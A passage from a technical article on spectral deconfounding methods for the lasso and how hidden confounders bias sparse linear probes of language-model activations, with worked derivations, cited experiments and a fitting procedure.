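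This is a hard case for the lasso. The confounders add a variance of about 6 to the response, six times the noise variance, but they change a typical coefficient by only about 0.004, according to the formula for $b$.

The plain lasso did badly whenever there were confounders. Trimming and Lava had much smaller errors throughout, and their errors were similar to each other. The Puffer transform did reasonably well at these dimensions, but its error rose sharply when $n$ and $p$ were close.

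PCA adjustment also did well when it removed exactly six components, especially when there was little noise. With more noise, trimming and Lava did slightly better because they keep more of the signal. In practice, though, the right number of components is unknown. Removing too many made PCA adjustment clearly worse than trimming, and removing too few was even worse.

In another simulation they kept the length of $b$ but rotated it to a random direction, and the plain lasso improved a lot. It can therefore tolerate a dense disturbance of a given size fairly well, and most of the damage comes from the disturbance lying along the directions in which the data vary most. PCA adjustment was now consistently worse than trimming or Lava, because the components it removed no longer contained most of the bias.

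Ćevid and colleagues also set $b$ to zero and left $X$ unchanged, so the columns still shared six strong factors but they no longer biased the coefficients. Trimming, Lava and the plain lasso then performed about equally well, though the lasso was slightly better when there were many factors and slightly worse when there were few. They conclude that there is "essentially nothing to lose" by trimming.

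In all of these simulations, however, every confounder affects every column and the background is equally strong in all directions, which are ideal conditions for the theory. Guo and colleagues varied the first condition in simulations with 300 rows, 1,000 columns and three confounders. Their method, which builds on the trim transform, still worked well when each confounder affected only 5% of the columns. Ulmer and colleagues tested random forests on 500 columns and found a more gradual change as confounders affected more columns. Spectral deconfounding beat the ordinary forest even when confounding was sparse, but its results resembled those without confounding only once about 200 columns were affected.

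### The gene-expression test

For real data, Ćevid and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 samples of human skeletal muscle. The first several singular values of the data matrix are much larger than the rest. The dataset includes 65 proxies for hidden confounders, such as principal components of the donors' genotypes, so one can compare results before and after removing them.

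The researchers treated one randomly chosen gene as the response and predicted it from the others. For each model size from 1 to 20, they selected genes from the original data and again after regressing out 5, 15 or all 65 of the proxies. A method that resists confounding should select similar sets of genes before and after the adjustment.

They compared the two selections using the Jaccard distance, which is the number of genes in exactly one of the lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten genes with five in common have a distance of $10/15 \approx 0.67$, and lists with none in common have a distance of 1. For one response gene, with five proxies removed, the plain lasso's two lists shared almost no genes, while those from trimming and Lava overlapped much more. Across 500 response genes, trimming and Lava consistently had lower average distances than the lasso. The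 distances rose for every method as more proxies were removed.

These distances measure stability, not correctness. Nobody knows the true coefficients, and a method that always selected the same wrong genes would have a distance of zero. The comparison also somewhat favors trimming. Many of the proxies are PEER factors, which are hidden factors that a statistical model has estimated from the expression data themselves. They probably overlap with the leading singular directions, which trimming shrinks, so removing them should have little effect on the trimmed results.

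Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of the dataset with 706 samples and 12,646 genes. They ranked genes by statistical significance, using ten response genes. Their method gave more stable long lists than its unadjusted counterpart, but they saw no large gains for short lists, where removing the proxies replaced most of the top genes with either method. The two tests differ in both methods and data, so the second doesn't refute the first. But a sparse probe is a short list of features, so the second result is less encouraging for sparse probes.

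The significance tests were more favorable. On the original data, the unadjusted method flagged many more genes as significant than the adjusted one. After the proxies were regressed out, the two methods agreed much more closely, as one would expect if confounding had produced many of the extra findings.

### Confidence intervals, forests and boosting

A lasso coefficient doesn't come with a valid confidence interval, because the penalty shrinks it towards zero by an unknown amount. The doubly debiased lasso of Guo and colleagues corrects for both this shrinkage and hidden confounding. To estimate the coefficient of one column, it first fits a lasso to trimmed data. It then predicts that column from all the others, again after trimming, and uses the residuals to correct the first estimate.

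With more columns than rows, and under conditions similar to those above, the estimate is approximately normal. Its variance approaches the lowest that an unbiased linear estimator could achieve in an ordinary regression without confounders, provided one trims only a small share of the singular values but more of them than there are confounders. Trimming at the median at most doubles this variance. In simulations with three confounders and 300 rows, shrinking the top six singular values was enough. But when there were few columns relative to rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, because the intervals narrow as rows are added while the bias from $b$ remains.

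Ulmer and colleagues extended the method to random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. In one simulated dataset with 20 confounders, four of the 500 columns affected the response. Their forest ranked those four as the most important, while an ordinary forest ranked none of them higher than 134th.

Nava and colleagues tested gradient boosting on house prices in 506 districts of Boston, hiding the districts' locations from the model. They also fitted a reference model that had the coordinates. The mean squared difference from the reference model's predictions was 5.26 for spectrally deconfounded boosting and 45.40 for ordinary boosting. The reference is only a model, so this isn't a comparison with the truth. But the adjustment helped even though the dataset has only about a dozen predictors, which is far from the setting of the theorems.

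### Can anyone adjust for confounders they haven't seen?

Wang and Blei (2018) proposed a closely related method, the "deconfounder", for problems with many possible causes of one outcome. In an example from *Multiple Causes* (2019), the causes are foods, the outcome is body fat, and lifestyle is a hidden confounder that affects both. The deconfounder fits a factor model to the causes and adjusts for the estimated factors as if they were measured confounders. Some researchers in causal inference have objected to this approach.

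D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that this can't work in general. One of the counterexamples is the linear model with a single confounder. Suppose the confounder's true effect on the response is $\delta$, and someone believes that it is only $\delta/c$. The coefficients

$$\beta + \Big(1 - \frac1c\Big)\,b ,$$

with a suitable change in the noise variance, then produce exactly the same distribution of $X$ and $Y$ as the true ones. Setting $c = 1$ gives $\beta$, and a very large $c$ gives $\beta + b$, as if there were no confounding. The data can rule out a value of $c$ only if it would make the noise variance negative. In a numerical example, the candidates that fit equally well included effects of the opposite sign and effects nearly twice the true size.

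Adding more causes doesn't necessarily reduce the ambiguity in $\beta$. D'Amour constructs a sequence of problems in which the ambiguity remains the same fraction of $\beta$ however many causes there are. But this sequence breaks both assumptions behind spectral deconfounding. Every entry of $\beta$ is nonzero, and the length of the confounder's effect vector stays fixed, whereas under A1 it grows like $\sqrt p$. When A1 holds and $\beta$ is sparse, the candidates for $\beta$ differ by less and less in any one column as $p$ grows, while the nonzero coefficients of $\beta$ stay the same size. We can then approximately identify $\beta$ as the candidate with only a few sizeable entries.

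D'Amour also proved, more generally, that even if the data determine the joint distribution of the confounder and the causes, they don't determine the causes' effects unless there is no confounding or we restrict the form of the relationship with the outcome. This is clearest when the causes reveal the confounder exactly. If a row of $X$ always shows whether a comment is about football, then no dataset contains the same row both with and without football, so we can't compare the two. With a linear model, we avoid this problem by assuming that football adds the same amount to the response whatever else is in the row.

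Assuming sparsity and linearity therefore resolves the objection, at least when there are many columns, but we can't fully check these assumptions from the data. Guo and colleagues suggest looking for a few outsized singular values as a sign of hidden confounding, but the simulation with $b = 0$ also had outsized singular values and no confounding bias. These values show that the columns share strong factors, which may or may not affect the response. If the true $\beta$ had a dense part along those factors, trimming would suppress it as though it were confounding.

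Another objection is that the adjustment may be unnecessary. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023) argue that naive regression needs weaker assumptions than factor models do. Nava and colleagues accept that under dense confounding ordinary least squares becomes unbiased as the number of columns grows, but reply that penalised methods still tend to fit $Xb$. Their reply seems right when there are fewer rows than columns, since some penalty is then unavoidable. The objection is stronger when there are far more rows than columns, because fitting by least squares and dropping the small weights might do nearly as well as trimming.

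D'Amour recommends that researchers who don't want to rely on such assumptions either measure a few proxies for the confounder or report how the estimated effects change over a range of assumed confounding strengths. *Multiple Causes* develops a version of the proxy approach that uses some of the causes as proxies when estimating the effects of others.

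## Do sparse probes suffer from the same confounding?

Linear probes do absorb attributes that correlate with their labels, and a strong, widely spread attribute can determine a concept direction almost entirely. The severity depends heavily on how the probe is fitted. What a deconfounded probe should recover is also less clear than in the statistical problem.

### Cause and effect in probing

A comment's toxicity label comes from its text, so changing a neuron while the network reads the comment doesn't change the label. The neuron therefore has no effect on the label for $\beta$ to measure, and "the true sparse $\beta$" has no obvious meaning.

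Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) separates experiments where a stimulus precedes the brain activity, such as hearing a tone, from experiments where the activity precedes a response, such as moving a hand. In both kinds, researchers can fit an encoding model, which predicts each measurement from the stimulus or response, or a decoding model, which predicts the stimulus or response from the measurements. Only the encoding model of a stimulus experiment supports unambiguous causal conclusions. *The right tool for the right question* (2017) illustrates this with a toy brain whose causes are known, where every other analysis could give wrong or contradictory answers.

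A toxicity probe is a decoding model of a stimulus experiment, with the text as the stimulus. Haufe and colleagues describe how a column that doesn't respond to the concept can still get weight because it cancels noise. Weichwald and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where a column responds to the concept but gets no weight. This can happen when the stimulus acts on a measurement $X_1$, which in turn acts on $X_2$. $X_2$ is then an effect of the stimulus, but it adds nothing once the decoder has $X_1$.

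Switching to an encoding model, such as the difference between class averages, doesn't fully solve this. Weichwald and colleagues can trust the encoding model because the experimenter randomises the stimulus, which rules out a common cause of stimulus and activity. Toxicity was not randomised across the comments on the sports site, so a common cause could still affect both toxicity and the model's activations.

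The statistical model fits better when the target is something the network does later, such as refusing a request. The activations are then among the causes of the response, and $\beta$ can describe the effect of changing them. If the probe reads the activations at one token, the activations at earlier tokens are natural hidden confounders, because they are related to the ones the probe reads and also influence the output through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. This is an argument from causal structure, not an experimental finding, but the choice of target does matter in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE latents most aligned with a truth probe with those that most influenced the model's own choice between "True" and "False", and only about 12% overlapped.

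For labels that come from the text, we can still define $\beta$ as the coefficients we would get by measuring the confounder, here football, and including it as an extra column in the regression. These coefficients describe associations rather than effects. This definition doesn't specify which attributes to adjust for. Football isn't part of toxicity, but adjusting for insults might remove much of what we mean by "toxicity".

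### A strong confounder in two directions

Suppose each activation vector is

$$x = y\,a + h\,g + e .$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent, $h$ is defined the same way for the confounder, and $e$ is noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Each attribute is present half the time, and the two agree in 90% of rows, so their correlation is $\rho = 0.8$. The encoding directions $a$ and $g$ are perpendicular. Let $|a| = 1$, $|g| = 10$ and $s^2 = 1$, so the confounder shifts the activations ten times as far as the concept.

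If $y$ and $h$ were uncorrelated, the difference in means and the least-squares weights would both point exactly along $a$. Even with $y$ and $h$ correlated, the weights on $x$ from a regression that included $h$ as a column would point exactly along $a$. Any angle between a fitted direction and $a$ is therefore due to confounding.

The difference in means is proportional to $a + \rho g$, which has length 1 along $a$ and 8 along $g$. It therefore lies 83 degrees from the concept's encoding direction and is nearly parallel to the confounder's.

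Least squares starts from the same vector, because $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = a + \rho g$, but multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance matrix. In coordinates along $a$ and $g$,

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} |a|^2 + s^2 & \rho|a||g| \\ \rho|a||g| & |g|^2 + s^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} |a| \\ \rho |g| \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} |a|\,\big(s^2 + |g|^2(1-\rho^2)\big) \\ \rho\,|g|\,s^2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

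The ratio of confounder weight to target weight is then

$$\frac{\rho\,|g|\,s^2}{|a|\,\big(s^2 + |g|^2(1-\rho^2)\big)} = \frac{8}{37} \approx 0.22 ,$$

which puts the least-squares direction only 12 degrees from $a$.

This ratio equals the difference-in-means ratio, $\rho|g|/|a|$, multiplied by $s^2/(s^2 + |g|^2(1-\rho^2))$. The denominator of that factor is the variance along $g$ among rows with the same label. This variance is large (37, compared with 1 in an ordinary direction) because the confounder disagrees with the label in a tenth of the rows. Least squares therefore gives $g$ less weight.

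Least squares discounts a stronger confounder more. With the other numbers fixed, the least-squares angle peaks at 34 degrees when $|g|$ is about 1.7, then shrinks towards zero as $|g|$ grows further. This is another form of the blessing of dimensionality, since a confounder that moves many columns has a long $g$. The difference in means applies no such discount, so it moves closer to $g$ as $|g|$ grows.

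Penalised fits fall between ordinary least squares and the difference in means. Adding a ridge penalty $\lambda|w|^2$ to the average squared error adds $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so $s^2$ becomes $s^2 + \lambda$ in the formula. As $\lambda$ grows, the discount shrinks towards zero and the ridge direction approaches the difference in means. The table gives the angle from $a$ for several correlations.

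| Correlation of concept and confounder | Least squares | Ridge, $\lambda = 10$ | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4° | 33° | 79° |
| 0.8 | 12° | 62° | 83° |
| 0.9 | 24° | 73° | 84° |
| 0.99 | 73° | 83° | 84° |

A strong, dense confounder biases the difference in means and heavily penalised fits far more than it biases a full regression. But there are often too few examples to fit a full regression. Kantamneni and colleagues trained their ordinary probes on at most 1,024 examples per dataset, while an activation vector in their main model, Gemma-2-9B, has 3,584 coordinates, so they had to restrict the fit in some way.

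The usual conversion from decoding weights to an encoding direction makes things worse here. Multiplying the least-squares weights by the covariance matrix gives back $a + \rho g$, so the direction goes from 12 degrees off to 83. (Removing the strongest direction of variation first would bring either method to within 5 degrees of $a$, though only because the confounder dominates so clearly.)

A small angle also doesn't mean that the probe ignores the confounder. Switching the confounder on moves the score by $2\,w\cdot g$, and switching the concept on moves it by $2\,w\cdot a$. For least squares the ratio of these is

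$$\frac{w \cdot g}{w \cdot a} = \frac{\rho\,|g|^2 s^2}{|a|^2\big(s^2 + |g|^2(1-\rho^2)\big)} = \frac{80}{37} \approx 2.2 .$$

The direction looks nearly right, but the probe's score responds more than twice as strongly to the confounder as to the concept, because the confounder shifts the activations much further. For the difference in means, the ratio is 80. Making the confounder even stronger leaves the least-squares ratio at about 2.2, while making the concept clearer, with $|a| = 5$, lowers it to 0.09. Using $h$ helps least squares predict $y$ whenever the activations give only a noisy reading of $y$ itself, since $h$ is good evidence about $y$. The 12-degree angle may be small enough for interpreting the weights, but it doesn't make the probe suitable for monitoring toxicity on another site.

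### Five neurons among a thousand

Sparse probes have the further problem of choosing which neurons to use. Suppose the concept raises five of 1,000 neurons by 0.5, and the confounder shifts all 1,000 by 0.6, some up and some down. The confounder's correlation with the concept is again 0.8.

The confounder then shifts every mean difference by $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, up or down. In a target neuron where the two shifts have the same sign, the mean difference has size $0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98$. Where they have opposite signs, it has size $0.5 - 0.48 = 0.02$. The other 995 neurons each have a mean difference of size 0.48, although the concept doesn't affect them.

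Ranking by mean difference therefore puts some of the target neurons at the top and the rest at the bottom. If the signs are random, the top five contain all the target neurons with probability 1/32. More data wouldn't help, because these are the true mean differences.

Suppose the signs match in three of the target neurons and differ in two, and each neuron has independent noise of variance 1. With unlimited rows, unpenalised least squares gives all five target neurons about 35 times the weight of any other neuron, so keeping the five largest weights would find them. The lasso does much worse. It first selects the three neurons that ranking finds, because it also starts with the neurons that covary most with the label. As the penalty falls, it then adds all 995 irrelevant neurons before either of the two remaining targets.

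The order in which the lasso selects neurons matters because a sparse probe keeps only the first few. A researcher who took the first five or ten would miss two relevant neurons and could not tell from the accuracy, because the irrelevant neurons predict the label quite well through the confounder. Spectral deconfounding was designed for this kind of problem.

### Tests with a known confounder

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with data in which a second attribute matched the label in 90% of cases, the same correlation as in these examples. One probe, for instance, was trained to predict whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the second attribute was whether it praised the food. Klein then edited reviews so that only the second attribute changed, and measured how far the probe's score moved as a fraction of the gap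 between the two classes. This fraction is the ratio $w\cdot g / w\cdot a$ from the worked example.

Accuracy can't reveal this kind of dependence. Let $T$ be the concept and $N$ the second attribute, each coded as 0 or 1, and compare the scores $T$ and $T + 0.5N$. Both rank every positive example above every negative one, since positives score at least 1 and negatives at most 0.5, even though the second score also depends on $N$.

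For each pair of attributes, Klein compared 70 ordinary probes, including differences in means and ridge-penalised logistic regressions at several layers. The table shows how far the edits moved the scores of the Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Concept | Correlated attribute | Shift in score, as a share of the class gap |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for service | Praise for food | 54–83% |
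| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% |
| Negative review | Writing in the first person | 11–22% |
| Negative review | Negation | 3–12% |

These probes also tracked their concepts. Editing the service part of a restaurant review changed the service score by about the full gap between classes. But equally accurate probes differed several-fold in how much they also responded to other features of the text, and in some settings the more accurate probes responded to them more.

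Klein also trained probes on data in which the two attributes were uncorrelated. The systematic shifts nearly vanished for three of the four pairs, so the correlation in the training data was their main cause. The first-person case is especially clear because the use of "I" or "my" has almost nothing to do with sentiment in natural reviews. Probes learned to rely on it only because Klein selected the data to make it predictive.

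For service and food, some sensitivity remained even without the correlation (2–28% in Qwen). The encoding directions of the two kinds of praise overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, whereas the directions in the worked example were perpendicular. When directions overlap this much, a probe for one attribute will tend to respond to the other regardless of the dataset, so calling this confounding in the statisticians' sense would be misleading.

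It is unclear how much of the response to negation should be adjusted away. Language models edited the Amazon reviews, and replacing "not good" with "bad" can make an opinion harsher as well as remove a negation. Edits to negation moved the scores by about the same absolute amount whether or not the training data contained the correlation. So at least part of the response seems to be a legitimate reaction to sentiment, and suppressing that part would damage the probe.

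Klein's toxicity data come closest to the football example. The correlated attribute was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. After training on correlated data, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. This result doesn't depend on edits, which matters because two language models acting as judges rejected most of the edits in this dataset.

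None of these probes was sparse, and all used ordinary activations rather than SAE latents. Mueller and colleagues tested both sparse probes and latents under controlled correlations, but with much simpler text. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and oversampled some combinations to create correlations. They trained the probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then tested them on sentences where the four concepts were uncorrelated.

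When the training data were balanced too, each ordinary probe was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. As the training correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain rose to 0.5, the correlation between each probe's score and the right concept stayed about the same. The probes still did better than the SAEs up to a training correlation of about 0.9, and then got sharply worse. The pattern was similar when past tense and passive voice were the correlated pair.

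Mueller and colleagues conclude that spurious correlates may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. This looks more reassuring than Klein's results, but the least-squares formula suggests how both could be right. With a clear concept ($|a| = 5$, $|g| = 10$), the score's response to the confounder, relative to its response to the concept, is only 0.03 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.18 at 0.9, but then rises steeply to 1.3 at 0.99. Concepts in sentences from a small grammar are probably very clear. Natural reviews are messier, so the steep rise would begin at a lower correlation.

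Mueller and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the $k$ neurons for a sparse probe on Pythia-70M: by largest mean difference, and by largest weight in a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The L1 method did better for small $k$, but the mean difference generally overtook it somewhere between 5 and 10 neurons. This only partly fits the five-neuron example. We would expect the L1 method to do better at small $k$ if it picks fewer neurons that mostly carry the confounder. The mean difference may overtake it because the probe is refit after selection, and the refit can use neurons that mostly carry the confounder to subtract it from the others. In any case, a longer list of neurons chosen by mean difference can make a good probe even if they don't all encode the concept.

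They also steered the models by setting the SAE latent most correlated with a concept to five times its usual maximum, which nearly always changed other concepts too. For a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, trained on data with a correlation of only 0.1, the unintended changes together averaged four times the size of the intended one. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio was about three and a half. Since the ratio was no higher at the stronger correlation, confounding in the training data can't be the main cause of the unintended changes. The experiment also doesn't show that a confounded probe steers badly, because the researchers steered with latents rather than probe weights.

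### Cues that nobody planted

In ordinary datasets, the confounders are whatever correlated features the data happen to contain. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a probe for grammatical category, which could succeed by recognising individual words because many words nearly always belong to one category. They reverse the regression and predict activations from several labelled features at once, which separates correlated features as long as they are all labelled.

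An experiment on images demonstrates this more directly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each probe. For each object, they then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly flagged. A horse probe, for example, might flag a field with no horse in it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images, using no images that contained the object. These second probes still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing.

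The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sink and toilet, which tend to appear in similar scenes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Consistent with this, synthetic images that strongly activate the car probe seem to show roads and vegetation.

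The comparison probably overstates the problem, though. The second probe learned from images that the standard probe selected, so the two would be somewhat similar in any case. False positives might also share real features with the object. Cows have legs and coats, as horses do, so training a probe on cows would help it find horses for reasons that have little to do with the background.

Their probes had far more coordinates than training images, and every training set was perfectly separable. A classifier trained on such data has little information for discounting a confounded direction, and the worked example suggests that its weight vector should resemble the difference in means. They did find that the two kinds of vector were surprisingly similar and that visualisations of them were usually indistinguishable.

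Subtracting the false-positive vector from the car vector made the roads and vegetation much less prominent. But this kind of repair isn't safe to rely on in general. Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found in theory and in experiments that methods for removing an unwanted concept from a network's representation can be counterproductive.

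Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) did an early study of whether a confounder changes how localised a behaviour appears in a language model. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, they estimated how much of a prompt's effect on the toxicity of the model's reply passes through each MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. Some topics attract more toxic replies than others, so an MLP that responds to politics could look responsible for toxicity. They sorted the prompts into three topics and reweighted them to remove the correlation between topic and prompt.

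After the adjustment, toxicity was spread over more of the MLPs in both Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, more clearly in Bloomz. If this is right, a confounder can make a behaviour look more localised than it is, and a sparse probe that needs only a few columns isn't good evidence that the concept is confined to those columns. But the experiments were preliminary. The share of toxic replies from Bloomz ranged only from 6.6% to 8.7% across topics, so topic was a weak confounder as measured, and no MLPs had yet been disabled to check the result. The experiments also used mediation analysis rather than probing, although their target was the model's own output, which is the kind of target for which the statisticians' causal model makes most sense.

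The clearest cases of confounding in sparse probes come from Kantamneni and colleagues, who could look up what each selected SAE latent responds to. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, a single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) That latent responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The probe used only the last token, which was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. Another latent, which responds to strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78.

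Ordinary probes also learned the punctuation cue. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their plain logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The sparse probe was not especially vulnerable to this cue, and its short list of readable latents made the cue easier to notice.

They also tested whether spurious latents explain why sparse probes do badly on new kinds of text. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight selected latents by relevance and then dropped the least relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one improved the AUC on the new text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from switching to the new text.

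In one of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. That latent encodes the right concept, but only in English, so removing a confounder wouldn't fix it.

The punctuation cue is a real confounder, but spectral deconfounding is poorly suited to removing it. The method works only when confounding is dense, and a single latent captured most of this cue. Capping the largest singular values would weaken the cue only if it dominated the variation in the data.

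## How would the adjustment be applied to activations and yes-or-no labels?

With a squared-error loss, spectral deconfounding applies to probes almost unchanged. The activation matrix serves as the predictors and the label, coded as 0 or 1, as the response. Most probes use the logistic loss, which requires a different approach.

A working procedure for a sparse probe looks like this:

1. Set the test texts aside before doing anything else, because the transformation mixes the rows it is applied to.
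2. Subtract each column's mean from $X$ and the mean label from $y$. Any rescaling of the columns also belongs here, since it changes the singular vectors.
3. Compute the $n \times n$ matrix $XX^\top$. Its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors $u_i$, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values $d_i^2$.
4. Take the median of the nonzero singular values as the cap, build the trim transform $F$, and compute $\tilde X = FX$ and $\tilde y = Fy$.
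5. Run the lasso of $\tilde y$ on $\tilde X$ without an intercept, with the software's automatic standardising turned off. Lower the penalty until $k$ columns have nonzero weights.
6. Score a new text with activations $x$ as $\bar y + \hat\beta \cdot (x - \bar x)$, where $\bar y$ and $\bar x$ are the training means.

The weights $\hat\beta$ apply to a new text's ordinary activations, without multiplying by $F$, which has one row and one column per training text. The decomposition takes little compute when there are few texts. With 1,024 of them, $XX^\top$ has 1,024 rows and columns even if $X$ has a million columns.

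### Why the labels need transforming too

It is tempting to adjust the activations and leave the labels alone. But the adjusted matrix is the same whether we mix the rows of $X$ or its columns:

$$\tilde X = FX = XG, \qquad G = V\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde d_i/d_i)\,V^\top .$$

If we transform the labels along with the activations, the equation $Fy = FX\beta + F\epsilon$ has the same $\beta$ as before, so the lasso still penalises the weights of actual neurons or latents. Rohe (2014), in *A note relating ridge regression and OLS p-values to preconditioned sparse penalized regression*, explains that the Puffer transform keeps the lasso penalty in the correct basis because it multiplies from the left, whereas rotating the columns would put the penalty in the wrong basis.

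If we leave the labels alone, we fit the probe to the altered activations $Gx$, and its weights $\beta'$ correspond to weights $G\beta'$ on the original columns. Reading $\beta'$ directly would make the confounding worse, because its weights are inflated along the top directions, where a dense confounder lies. If the cap reduces a singular value from 100 to 10, the least-squares entry of $\beta'$ along that direction is ten times the original weight. Multiplying by $G$ corrects the size but makes zero weights nonzero, so the probe is no longer sparse.

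Whitening the activations has the same drawback. Take two neurons with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The symmetric whitening matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.49 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.49 \end{pmatrix},$$

so a probe that uses only the first whitened coordinate has weights of 1.49 and $-0.75$ on the two neurons. It is 1-sparse in the whitened coordinates and uses both neurons in the original ones. Other versions of whitening make this worse. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), the whitened coordinates are rescaled principal components, and each of these generally involves every column.

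### What the adjustment does to a probe's weights

We can see the effect of any spectral adjustment on a ridge probe one singular direction at a time. Let $c_i = u_i^\top y / d_i$ be the weight that ordinary least squares gives to the $i$-th right singular vector, and let $w_i$ be the weight in the new fit. Apart from terms that don't involve the weights, the transformed squared error plus the penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ is

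$$\sum_i \Big[\tilde d_i^{\,2}\,(c_i - w_i)^2 + \lambda w_i^2\Big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde d_i^{\,2}}{\tilde d_i^{\,2} + \lambda}\; c_i .$$

Without a penalty, $\lambda = 0$ and $w_i = c_i$ in every direction whose new singular value isn't zero. If $n$ is larger than $p$ and $X$ has full column rank, these directions cover the whole space, so unpenalised least squares gives the same weights with or without $F$. If $X$ has more columns than rows, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, but $F$ doesn't change the shortest one. The adjustment therefore acts only through the penalty, except in PCA adjustment, which sets some $\tilde d_i$ to zero and removes those directions from the fit.

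With a penalty $\lambda$, each direction keeps a fraction $\tilde d_i^{\,2}/(\tilde d_i^{\,2}+\lambda)$ of its least-squares weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the same rule for plain ridge in different units, where a direction's weight is its covariance with the target divided by the sum of its variance and $\lambda/n$.

Whitening gives the simplest result. It turns the activation matrix into $\sqrt n\,U$, which has all its singular values equal to $\sqrt n$. A squared-error ridge probe on this matrix has weight $\sqrt n\,u_i^\top y/(n+\lambda)$ on the $i$-th whitened coordinate. Returning to the original coordinates multiplies that by $\sqrt n/d_i$, which gives

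$$w_i = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,c_i .$$

With whitened activations and squared error, the ridge penalty shrinks every component of the weight vector by the same factor, so the probe always points in the same direction as the least-squares solution.

Suppose the singular values are 100, 10 and 1, the penalty is $\lambda = 100$, and the cap is 10. These are the shares of the least-squares weights that each method keeps:

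| Method | $d = 100$ | $d = 10$ | $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ridge | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Trim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Lava, threshold 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| PCA adjustment, one component | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Whitening, all values set to 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Plain ridge gives the strongest direction twice as much weight as the middle one. Trimming gives those two equal weight but still suppresses the weakest direction, whereas whitening gives all three equal weight.

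Equal shares are risky because least-squares weights along weak directions are mostly noise. Emneby and colleagues show that a direction unrelated to the target typically gets a least-squares weight of $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target and $\sigma_v$ is that of the activations along the direction. In the example, the weakest direction's weight has 100 times as much noise as the strongest direction's. Trimming leaves 1% of the noise in the weakest direction's weight, while whitening leaves half.

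In the two-direction example from the previous section, the concept and the confounder had a correlation of 0.8, and a ridge probe with $\lambda = 10$ was 62 degrees from the concept's encoding direction. If we cap the variance in every direction at the background level of 1, all directions keep the same share, and the ridge probe is 12 degrees away whatever the penalty. This is the least-squares angle, so trimming removed only the confounding that the penalty added. At a correlation of 0.99, the trimmed ridge probe would still be 73 degrees away.

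A sparse probe can do better than this. In the example with five relevant neurons among 1,000, the plain lasso added all 995 irrelevant neurons before the last two relevant ones. After trimming, with unlimited rows, every direction has the same variance, so the lasso moves each least-squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount. Each of the five relevant neurons has about 35 times the weight of any irrelevant one, so the lasso selects all five first. The confounder still affects the least-squares weights, but it adds so little to each one that the L1 penalty removes its effect.

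These derivations depend on the squared error. With a logistic loss, Holstege and colleagues show that the ordinary L2 penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_k v_k^2/\ell_k$, where $v_k$ is the weight on the $k$-th whitened coordinate and $\ell_k$ is the variance along it before whitening. For the same effect on the score, the penalty is therefore larger along a low-variance direction. Whitening removes this difference, but the result isn't exactly the unpenalised direction, which it would be with squared error.

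The preference for high-variance directions can remain even without a penalty. When some boundary separates the training classes perfectly, a logistic probe trained by gradient descent without a penalty approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A vector's length depends on the coordinates, so whitening changes which classifier the probe approaches. Probes are often trained on data with more columns than rows, which makes the classes easy to separate. Exact whitening is also unstable in that case, so Holstege and colleagues first adjust the estimated variances.

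### The problem with yes-or-no labels

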